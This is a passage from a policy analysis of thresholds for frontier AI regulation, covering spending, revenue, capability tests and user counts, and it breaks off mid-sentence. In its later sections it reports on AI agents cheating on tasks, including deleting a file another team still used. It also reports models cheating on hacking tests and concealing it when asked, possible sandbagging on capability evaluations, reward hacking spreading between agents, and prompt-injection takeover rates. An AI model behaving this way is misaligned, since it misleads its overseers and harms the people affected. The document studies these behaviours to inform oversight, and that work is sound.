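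Ball and Ramakrishnan also have doubts about regulating uses. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. It counted small steps toward a decision as decisions, so a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. The insurer with the letter sorter might well have needed one too. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal excludes such narrow systems.

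These are good reasons to regulate a company's conduct as a whole, but weaker reasons to select companies by how much they spend. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could achieve many of the same benefits by using a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers and then imposing duties on the whole company. SB 53 already works partly this way, since it requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

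### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier. A test that includes planned spending can cover a company earlier than a revenue test can, because a company has to budget for a large training run before it has anything to sell.

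*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by Ball (2025), sets a lower spending threshold of $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same amount and period but adds a revenue condition. Ball's draft would also require a developer with 25 million monthly American users, whose products minors might foreseeably use, to publish a description of how its models should behave, however little it spends. The draft thus uses spending for catastrophic risk and mainly reach for the protection of children, roughly in line with the formula for expected harm.

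Stability is the main argument for a company-level trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies and their spending to change much more slowly than the models do, so legislators could update the threshold less often. In the United States, the leading companies have stayed fairly constant, but their finances have not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's annualized revenue rose from nothing to about $100 million during 2023 and to about $1 billion during 2024. A dollar threshold may therefore need revision almost as often as a training compute threshold.

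Spending is also hard to measure. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3, from which it made R1, at about $5.6 million, or 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, but that figure includes machines shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew, and equipment that may serve other purposes for years. Under a $1 billion threshold, the accounting rules could therefore determine whether the law covered DeepSeek.

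According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), if a law counts only the training that led directly to the final model, and ignores repeated computations and abandoned versions, developers can manipulate the total by leaving out substantial parts of their work. A company's total AI spending is harder to understate in this way because it includes the abandoned work.

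Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a reply to a later post by Ball, asks where a risk lies and whether a proposed rule targets it there. The risk from stolen training methods or careless hiring lies with the company. But a company's spending doesn't measure how well it guards its secrets or checks its staff, so the $1 billion threshold is only a proxy even for these risks.

### Six developers under two laws

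The table gives seven snapshots of six developers, with each one's leading model at the time. The figures come from company announcements and press reports, and most are approximate. None of the six had published its total spending on AI development, so the fourth column mostly shows money raised. The last two columns assume that each company had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. There is no public confirmation of this for most of them, and DeepSeek's R1 certainly used fewer.

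| Developer, date and model | Employees | Revenue | Money spent or raised | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 (R1) | Under 200 | About $7 million for all of 2025 | $5.6 million to $1.6 billion spent, depending on what counts | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Anthropic, early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 1,000 | About $390 million in 2024 | $8 billion in pledges from Amazon alone | Basic duties | Large |
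| Safe Superintelligence, April 2025 (none released) | About 20 | None | About $3 billion raised | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Amazon, end of 2025 (Nova 2) | About 1.6 million | $717 billion in 2025 | Unknown for AI alone | Large | Probably very large |
| Mistral, early 2026 (Large 3) | Several hundred | About $400 million, annualized | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | Basic duties | Large if it had spent $1 billion |
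| Anthropic, February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | A few thousand | $14 billion, annualized | $30 billion raised that month | Large | Probably very large |
| Moonshot AI, July 2026 (Kimi K3) | Just over 300 | About $300 million, annualized | $3.5 billion raised that month | Basic duties | Large if it had spent $1 billion |

Anthropic's early history suggests that a company can have reason to worry about its models helping people make weapons before its revenue reaches $500 million, which is a problem for a threshold set at that level. If Anthropic's annualized revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024, it took in about $390 million that year. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have been too small to owe a published safety framework. Yet in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model, because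 it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. The FRONTIER Act would have classed Anthropic as large, since its threshold of $50 million over three years is low for a company with a successful product.

Both rules miss Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. The company said at its launch that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Until it sells something, it could spend all of its $3 billion on one model and remain in the lowest tier. On these figures, it would also count as a small or medium-sized enterprise in the EU despite its billions in assets, because it had no turnover.

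DeepSeek's 2026 revenue, which California will use for 2027, may come very close to the state's threshold. The company earned $70.7 million in the first seven months. Four months at September's rate of about $83 million would bring the total to $404 million, and adding another $83 million for August would bring it to $487 million. Modest growth in the autumn would then move DeepSeek into the large tier, provided it also had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

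Amazon passes California's $500 million revenue threshold for reasons that have little to do with AI. At its 2025 rate, it takes in that much about every six hours, mostly from retail and from renting out computers. Meituan, the Chinese delivery platform, had revenue of about $47 billion in 2024. If Meituan and Moonshot each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, Meituan would owe California a full safety framework because of its delivery revenue, while Moonshot, whose model is better known, would owe only a basic report.

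### The argument over revenue

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for revenue thresholds. It has invested in Safe Superintelligence and Mistral, so it has a stake in which companies the law exempts. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), written for the firm, says the purpose of a threshold is to spare start-ups. Several of its points are sound for that purpose. A company with high revenue can hire lawyers and accountants. A start-up may have to spend $100 million on research just to compete, so a threshold based on training cost could cover it before it had earned anything.

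Training costs are hard to assign when developers build on one another's work. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek's own models. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the last training step cost under $1,000, while all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research cost close to $1 billion. They also estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run.

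Their case is weaker on risk. They argue that basing thresholds on compute or cost confuses inputs with the harms that regulation should prevent, and they prefer revenue because it reflects how people use AI. But revenue tracks use only loosely, because some models are free and some revenue comes from unrelated sales. The level they favor also matters. They mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which they say would probably still separate start-ups from larger providers. That threshold would have treated Anthropic, at $14 billion, as a start-up.

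*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, criticizes the revenue exemption from the other side. Its author writes that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", and that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, have sales above $500 million. That number exaggerates the problem, because only companies that train a frontier model have duties under the law, and the author concedes that nearly all the others will license one.

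Two of the critique's economic objections are stronger. A threshold can discourage companies from growing past it, as the theory of exemptions predicts, and a large company can pay a small exempt one to do the regulated work. The insurer could commission a frontier model from a start-up with $20 million in revenue. Neither company would then owe a safety framework, unless a court found that the insurer was also a frontier developer because it had "initiated the training". The author thinks SB 53 costs more than it achieves at companies of every size. But if risk has nothing to do with revenue, a legislature could just as consistently extend the heavier duties to small frontier developers.

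The California threshold is better defended as a test of a developer's resources than as a test of risk, and this reading fits its drafting history. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* states that the "large" category is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers. But annual revenue is a poor measure of resources. Moonshot and Safe Superintelligence each had billions of dollars from investors and would still fall below the threshold.

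The federal discussion draft of June 2026 relied on revenue more heavily than California does. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a frontier developer excluded anyone with $50 million or less in revenue. A company like Safe Superintelligence would have had no obligations under that draft. The July text removed the revenue condition from the lowest tier.

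Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the July tiers as matching scrutiny to risk. He notes that checking whether a company followed its own safety framework takes far less work than judging whether the framework is good enough, and approves of reserving the harder review for very large developers. This is a good reason to use the harder review sparingly, but it doesn't show that the companies with the most money need it most.

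King objects that the top tier misses a big spender with no revenue, like the research laboratory in the earlier comparison. He would let either revenue or spending qualify a company as very large. Spending alone would work better, because it would cover the laboratory but not a retailer with high sales and one mediocre frontier model.

### Affiliates, restructuring and foreign developers

A company might try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators have long experience with such schemes, and can hold owners responsible for a sham company or treat several businesses under common control as a single employer or bank. A regulator would also probably notice the split, because there are so few frontier developers.

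A statute still has to define control. Ball's draft includes anyone who holds 25% of the votes, can appoint most of the board or otherwise has a controlling influence. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 shows why a percentage alone isn't enough. Afterward, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it kept the power to appoint the company's directors. A percentage rule can also have odd results for start-ups. If a chipmaker that had spent $1 billion on AI research bought a quarter of a start-up's votes, Ball's draft would count that spending toward the start-up's total, even though the start-up's models hadn't changed.

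The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines affiliates as entities linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a company might well test the wording in court, because penalties under the bill can reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

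California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which could also change DeepSeek's position. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the fund High-Flyer. If High-Flyer managed $8 billion, charged a 1% fee and kept 20% of a 30% gain, it would earn $80 million plus $480 million, or $560 million. That would make DeepSeek a large developer in California even in a year when it had almost no sales itself, provided it had a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

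Rules about affiliates don't apply to companies that are connected only by contracts or by staff who move between them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of the start-up Inflection AI and licensed its models without buying the company. If a small firm had done the same, Inflection's past spending would not have counted toward the firm's total, even though it would have acquired most of what that money had paid for.

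Company records are even harder to use when the developer is foreign, because American regulators have little power to inspect the books of a private company in Beijing or Hangzhou. Models from such companies are widely used. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage in 2026 among the top models on OpenRouter, a large service that passes users' requests to different models.

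The July bill counts only AI spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". American lawyers normally take foreign commerce to mean trade between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese developer could argue that wages it pays in Beijing don't count. For an open-weight model, training compute may be easier to check than spending, since outsiders can often estimate it.

### What compliance costs

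The case for exempting small developers depends on how much compliance costs, but the debate has produced few cost estimates for frontier duties. Appenzeller and Perault warn of steep costs but give no figure, and *More on SB 53* calls compliance programs of this kind expensive without estimating them.

The best-known European estimates concern a different part of the AI Act, the rules for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. A 2021 study for the European Commission, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated the hours each duty would take and multiplied them by a wage. For a system costing €170,000 to develop, the total was about €29,000 a year, or 17% of the development cost. The largest items were testing for accuracy and robustness, at about €10,700, and human oversight, at about €7,800. A company with no quality-management system (documented procedures for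 checking its own work) would also have to set one up for €193,000 to €330,000 and maintain it for about €71,000 a year.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used these figures the same year to argue that a small business might pay up to €400,000, roughly the top of the range for setting up a quality-management system and maintaining it for the first year. CEPS researchers replied that the high figures apply only to companies that start with no relevant procedures. Neither estimate includes testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge or protecting its weights from spies, so they can't be applied to SB 53 or the EU's rules for systemic-risk models.

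Suppose compliance requires ten specialists at $500,000 each and an outside audit at $2 million, for a total of $7 million a year. That would have consumed DeepSeek's entire 2025 revenue, but less than a quarter of 1% of the money Safe Superintelligence had raised. A training run just above 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier developer, costs about $139 million at the prices used earlier, so $7 million is about 5% of the cost of one run. If the true cost of compliance is anywhere near this rough guess, the compute threshold already exempts most developers who couldn't afford it.

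A small headcount can make compliance difficult even for a well-funded company. Safe Superintelligence had about $150 million per employee and could have afforded almost any audit, but someone inside the company would still have to prepare the documents and answer the auditor's questions. If that took two people full time, it would occupy a tenth of the staff. This is a reason to give very small teams simpler forms and longer deadlines, as the EU does for some duties, but not to excuse them from testing.

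Better evidence on audit costs may arrive soon. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. King expects licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act to compete on speed, quality and price. If auditors' fees become public, legislators could compare them with developers' budgets to set a revenue threshold rather than guessing at one.

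Company records suit that comparison well. A regulator can also use them to set a fine large enough to deter a developer, or to judge whether it could compensate the people it harmed. But they are only loosely connected with danger. The largest training runs cost more than most companies have, so a developer with neither revenue nor investors is unlikely to lead the field. Among developers with enough money to compete, company records are a much weaker guide to who leads. Moonshot's annualized revenue in July 2026 was about 1/2,400 of Amazon's yearly sales and somewhat below what Mistral's had been a few months earlier, yet its Kimi K3 ranked above both companies' models. A company's accounts also don't distinguish between its models, which can differ greatly in capability.

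## Capability tests and trials with people

A capability test examines an individual model and measures something close to the danger it poses. A legislature could adopt the method the largest developers use in their safety frameworks, but would first have to fix several problems with it.

### How a company's own threshold works

OpenAI's safety framework names kinds of danger, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes levels of ability for each. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help toward a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if, among other things, it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Staff choose tests for each level, run them, and judge whether the model has reached it. If it has, the company adds safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows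 this order, with separate biology tests for the two levels and then a section on safeguards.

Whether a test result requires safeguards depends heavily on how the company words its own framework, as two releases in April 2026 show. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High for cyberattacks, added safeguards and started a trusted-access program. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its framework's thresholds two months earlier, so the result triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic still limited the model to selected organizations, though its framework didn't require this. California's SB 53 wouldn't have required it either, because the law penalizes large developers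 for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a common standard.

Even a threshold that stays in the framework can be hard to apply. Anthropic's upper biology threshold concerns significant help toward weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In April the company conceded that many models already cross it if read literally, but said that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind. A company can revise the wording of its own framework, but if the same wording were in a statute, a court would have to interpret it.

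### A threshold derived from expected harm

The paper, published in July 2026, proposes replacing these wordings with common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. For each type of attack, it calculates

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

The harm due to AI is the expected harm from attacks with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one type, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million.

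The paper then multiplies the result by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 when the public can use the model through the company's servers, lower when only vetted customers can, and possibly above 1 when the weights are open. If vetting cut exposure to a tenth, the model in the example would add $8 million. The method therefore accounts for something like reach as well as capability.

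For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the paper estimates that public access would add about $68 billion of harm a year. A developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of that level to bring the harm down to $1 billion. These numbers are very rough, because many of the inputs are judgments and the estimate leaves out any benefit from defenders using the same models. Nearly three-quarters of the estimated harm is spread across many incidents of phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, whereas the $1 billion in the state laws refers to a single event.

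The proposed threshold would require stronger safeguards for any model that sometimes completes the whole 32-step attack when it can use 100 million tokens per attempt. No model released before 2026 had done so. The threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
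| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The paper would count a model as crossing the threshold only if the lower end of a statistical confidence interval for its success rate is above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result. But with the type of interval it names, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Ten failures in ten attempts are also weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, since its true success rate could still be about 25%. A law would have to fix the number of attempts, as the paper recommends, and ten seems too few.

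Any such test also goes out of date. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that both models solved the institute's hardest simulated-network test so far, a company network with no deliberately planted way in. The July paper allows for this by proposing further thresholds, for finding new software flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks without human help.

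The paper sets no threshold for biological weapons. It divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the chance is 50% at the planning stage and 20% at each of the other five. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double the overall chance, but only from 0.016% to 0.032%. Existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on knowledge, and no test that several companies accept covers the whole process. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%. The paper also warns that automated laboratories may make the physical stages easier.

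### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether novices can turn a model's knowledge into laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a Cambridge, Massachusetts, laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

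The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

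Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

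So few people finished that the trial couldn't have reliably detected even a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models on novices, but it can't rule out a moderate one. It also didn't test whether people could obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

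Claude Opus 4, one of the models available in the trial, scored about 35% on the virology test, well above the experts' 22%. A law that imposed heavy duties on any model that beat the experts on that test would have covered it, even though novices with access to it and competing models got little measurable benefit on the full set of tasks.

Anthropic has since run trials with newer models, comparing the protocols people write with and without a model's help. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, scores were 1.82 times as high with help from Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. In the Mythos Preview trial, no plan was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences between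 models could be due to chance. The trials also measured written plans, which the novice trial suggests are easier to improve than laboratory work.

### Different conduct from one company's models

Capability tests measure what a model can do for someone who asks. A model working as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with software tools, may also do harm that nobody asked for. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

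Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A threshold based on the developer's headcount or revenue would treat all three alike. Anthropic's models also differed, with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the difference between Neon and Hydrogen is less certain, but the difference between Neon and Flash is far too large to be chance.

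Which company made a model seems to affect how much it cheats, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Both companies are much smaller than Google, so their size doesn't explain the difference, but their training methods might.

The ranking changes on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures how often attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. The Chinese financial site East Money, in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), reports that attackers succeeded 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two Gemini 4 models, the best results. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% of the time against a model from Nvidia, a far larger company than Moonshot. Because the ranking depends on the behavior tested, a legislature that wanted to regulate conduct would have to specify which conduct. Gray Swan pays for its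 public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to developers, so a regulator would want a second source.

### Objections to tying duties to tests

Developers get final test results only after training, which is too late for some duties. For example, a thief can copy the weights during training. Developers can test unfinished versions, and the previous model's results give some warning, but a duty to protect the weights during training must be based on something the developer can estimate before training starts. Duties at release can depend on the final results, as can duties on internal use if the law requires testing before employees start using the model widely.

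Tests can also miss abilities. In the 32-step attack, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A law needs a fixed limit so that results are comparable, but a well-funded attacker can use more tokens. The regulator should treat the score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability and set the threshold somewhat below the level that would worry it.

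A model might also do worse than it could if it recognizes a test of dangerous abilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* mentions this as one possible reason for Opus 4.6's lower result. Cheating, on the other hand, raises scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of a set of hacking tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

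The AI Security Institute had a similar experience with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's *最新安全评估报告* (2026). Most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute's staff therefore check the records of each run by hand before they publish a capability result. These checks work for cheating because it leaves traces such as a web search, but they probably work less well for a model that deliberately underperforms, since its record may look like an ordinary failure.

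Testing one agent at a time may also miss behavior that spreads between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Companies that sell teams of agents should therefore test them as teams.

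Cost is a stronger objection to some tests than to others. Ten attempts at the 32-step attack use up to a billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at $5 per million. Almost any developer of a capable model could afford that, plus the time of an engineer who can run the test properly. In the novice trial, by contrast, participants would have worked nearly 24,000 hours if everyone had attended every session, which comes to about $600,000 for their time alone at $25 an hour. The trial also took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months later, when newer models were available. A small developer couldn't repeat such a trial for each release, and there would be little point, since a public body could run one trial for many models at once.

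Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection, that developers will avoid looking for dangers they would have to act on, is harder to answer. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding an ability that would oblige the developer to spend $30 million on safeguards and delays. Testing then costs the developer an expected $7 million, while skipping the test costs nothing if the duty begins only when the developer finds the ability.

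Making the test compulsory removes that choice, but the developer can still test badly, with a small budget or an unsuitable method. A law could instead presume that a model has the ability until tests show otherwise. A developer that skipped the test would then owe the $30 million, so it would have a strong reason to test, but an even stronger reason to choose a test that finds nothing. Under either rule, someone other than the developer needs to design or check the tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent auditors who have access to confidential information and can choose their own criteria rather than just checking the company's. They also want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, which is a danger while the company pays for the audit.

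### Definitions that move with the best models

A legislature could avoid naming a particular score by defining regulated models relative to the most advanced ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, argues that a fixed compute threshold has no strong technical basis. It recommends that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, consult companies about it and update it regularly. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier model more simply, as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

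Such a definition covers a strong model however little compute or money went into it. Kimi K3 would have qualified at its release, despite Moonshot's small staff. The definition also doesn't need a new number whenever algorithms improve.

But a model's closeness to the best models doesn't directly measure how dangerous it is. If GPT-5.5 falls more than a year behind the best models in 2027, the one-year definition will no longer cover it, even though it will still be able to complete the 32-step attack. This may not matter if attackers can use better models just as easily, or if defenders have used those models to fix the flaws it exploits. It matters a good deal if the newer models have strong safeguards and somebody offers GPT-5.5 without them.

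The Center for Data Innovation wants its definition to track dangerous capabilities and also to keep the category relatively small. These aims can conflict. If a hundred models can help with a serious cyberattack, a definition can't do both. Like a compute threshold that rises with the largest training run, a relative definition is better at finding new dangers than at tracking old ones. A fixed capability threshold works better for tracking old dangers.

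### A cheap filter, then tests

Most of these difficulties are smaller if the law doesn't rely on a single measure. In the two-step design that Heim and Koessler recommend, training compute determines who must test, and the test results determine which further obligations apply. The developer knows it has to test before it knows the results, so it can't avoid testing by remaining ignorant of what its model can do.

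The EU's AI Act already works partly this way. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable because the developer knows the model best.

The filter limits what the tests can achieve. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and six are dangerous. The filter selects 50 models, including five of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify four of them. Better tests might identify the fifth, but not the sixth, because the filter did not select it and nobody has to test it. Missing a dangerous model is a far worse error than testing a harmless one.

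The filter should therefore let more models through to testing where the tests are cheap. The automated cyber test costs a few thousand dollars, so a regulator could require it of many more developers than the 10^26 threshold covers, and reserve expensive trials with people for models that do well on automated biology tests. The regulator could also require testing of models that score high on public benchmarks, which would catch efficient models like DeepSeek's R1. Outsiders can run those benchmarks on any model they can use, without the developer's cooperation. If a test still costs too much for a small developer, the government can pay for it or run it, as the AI Security Institute does with some of the largest companies' models.

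## Observation of deployed systems: user numbers and harm

Diffuse harm grows with the number of uses, so a legislature might make a company's duties grow with its reach. European law has gone furthest in this direction, mostly through rules written for social networks and online shops.

### The 45 million threshold in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts basic duties on every company that carries or hosts other people's content. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Services publish their own counts every six months, and the European Commission designates those that meet the threshold. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the relevant article, shows that a company can't avoid designation by failing to publish a count, because the Commission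 may rely on other information. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company and end if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

A company with a designated service must assess the service's risks every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include illegal content, harm to minors, interference with elections and damage to users' mental well-being. The company must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give approved researchers access to data. The designation does not depend on the company's headcount or revenue.

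*The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (European Commission, 2025) reviews the threshold of 45 million monthly users and finds it well calibrated. One of its examples is the clothing retailer Shein, which began hosting other sellers in the EU in June 2023. Shein reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it that April. This is good evidence that the Commission can use the threshold to identify large services quickly, but the review didn't examine whether services above the threshold do more harm per user than those below it.

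### ChatGPT's designation

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT's web search function, not for ChatGPT as a whole. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the function had 11.2 million EU users in October 2024 and averaged 41.3 million a month in the six months to March 2025. The next count, in October 2025, was 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. That was far above the threshold, but the Commission took another ten months to act.

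ChatGPT's user count was never in dispute, but the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties apply only to online platforms and online search engines. The Act's drafters finished it before chatbots became popular, so the European Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT was either. The Commission was still assessing this in April 2026, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). On August 31 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties don't yet apply as of early December 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest count as 185.6 million users, more than four times the threshold.

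It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function might still be covered, because a designated company must also assess risks from "related systems". The answer matters for mental health because somebody who tells ChatGPT that he wants to die usually isn't searching the web, so Europe's strictest reach-based duties may not apply to that conversation.

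### The AI Act's 10,000 business users

The Digital Services Act counts the users of a service, while the AI Act counts the users of a model. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high market impact if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Market impact is one of the seven criteria for designating a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk.

This presumption is weaker than the one for training compute, because a model with 10,000 business users meets only one criterion, and its obligations don't change unless the Commission decides to designate it. The Commission could also base a designation on other criteria alone. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, partly because of its specialized inputs and outputs and its advanced capability.

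A threshold of 10,000 businesses is very low as a measure of reach. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so this is about one in 3,000 of them, while the Digital Services Act's threshold is one in ten residents. The text also refers to businesses to which the model "has been made available", whether or not they use it, so a model offered by a large cloud company could arguably meet the threshold on its first day. The criterion probably separates commercial models from research projects, but it can't do much to rank the commercial ones.

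In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research center, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) considered what would happen to a model that the Commission designated partly for its reach. They found that the four risks singled out in the third draft of the Code of Practice all came from advanced capabilities. Some of the resulting duties, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, would not reduce a popular chatbot's political bias. Others, such as reporting, are general enough to help, since a developer can cover bias in the same document as weapons knowledge.

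### One rate applied to a large and a small product

Company data make it possible to work through an example. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The same rate can be applied to a product with 200,000 weekly users:

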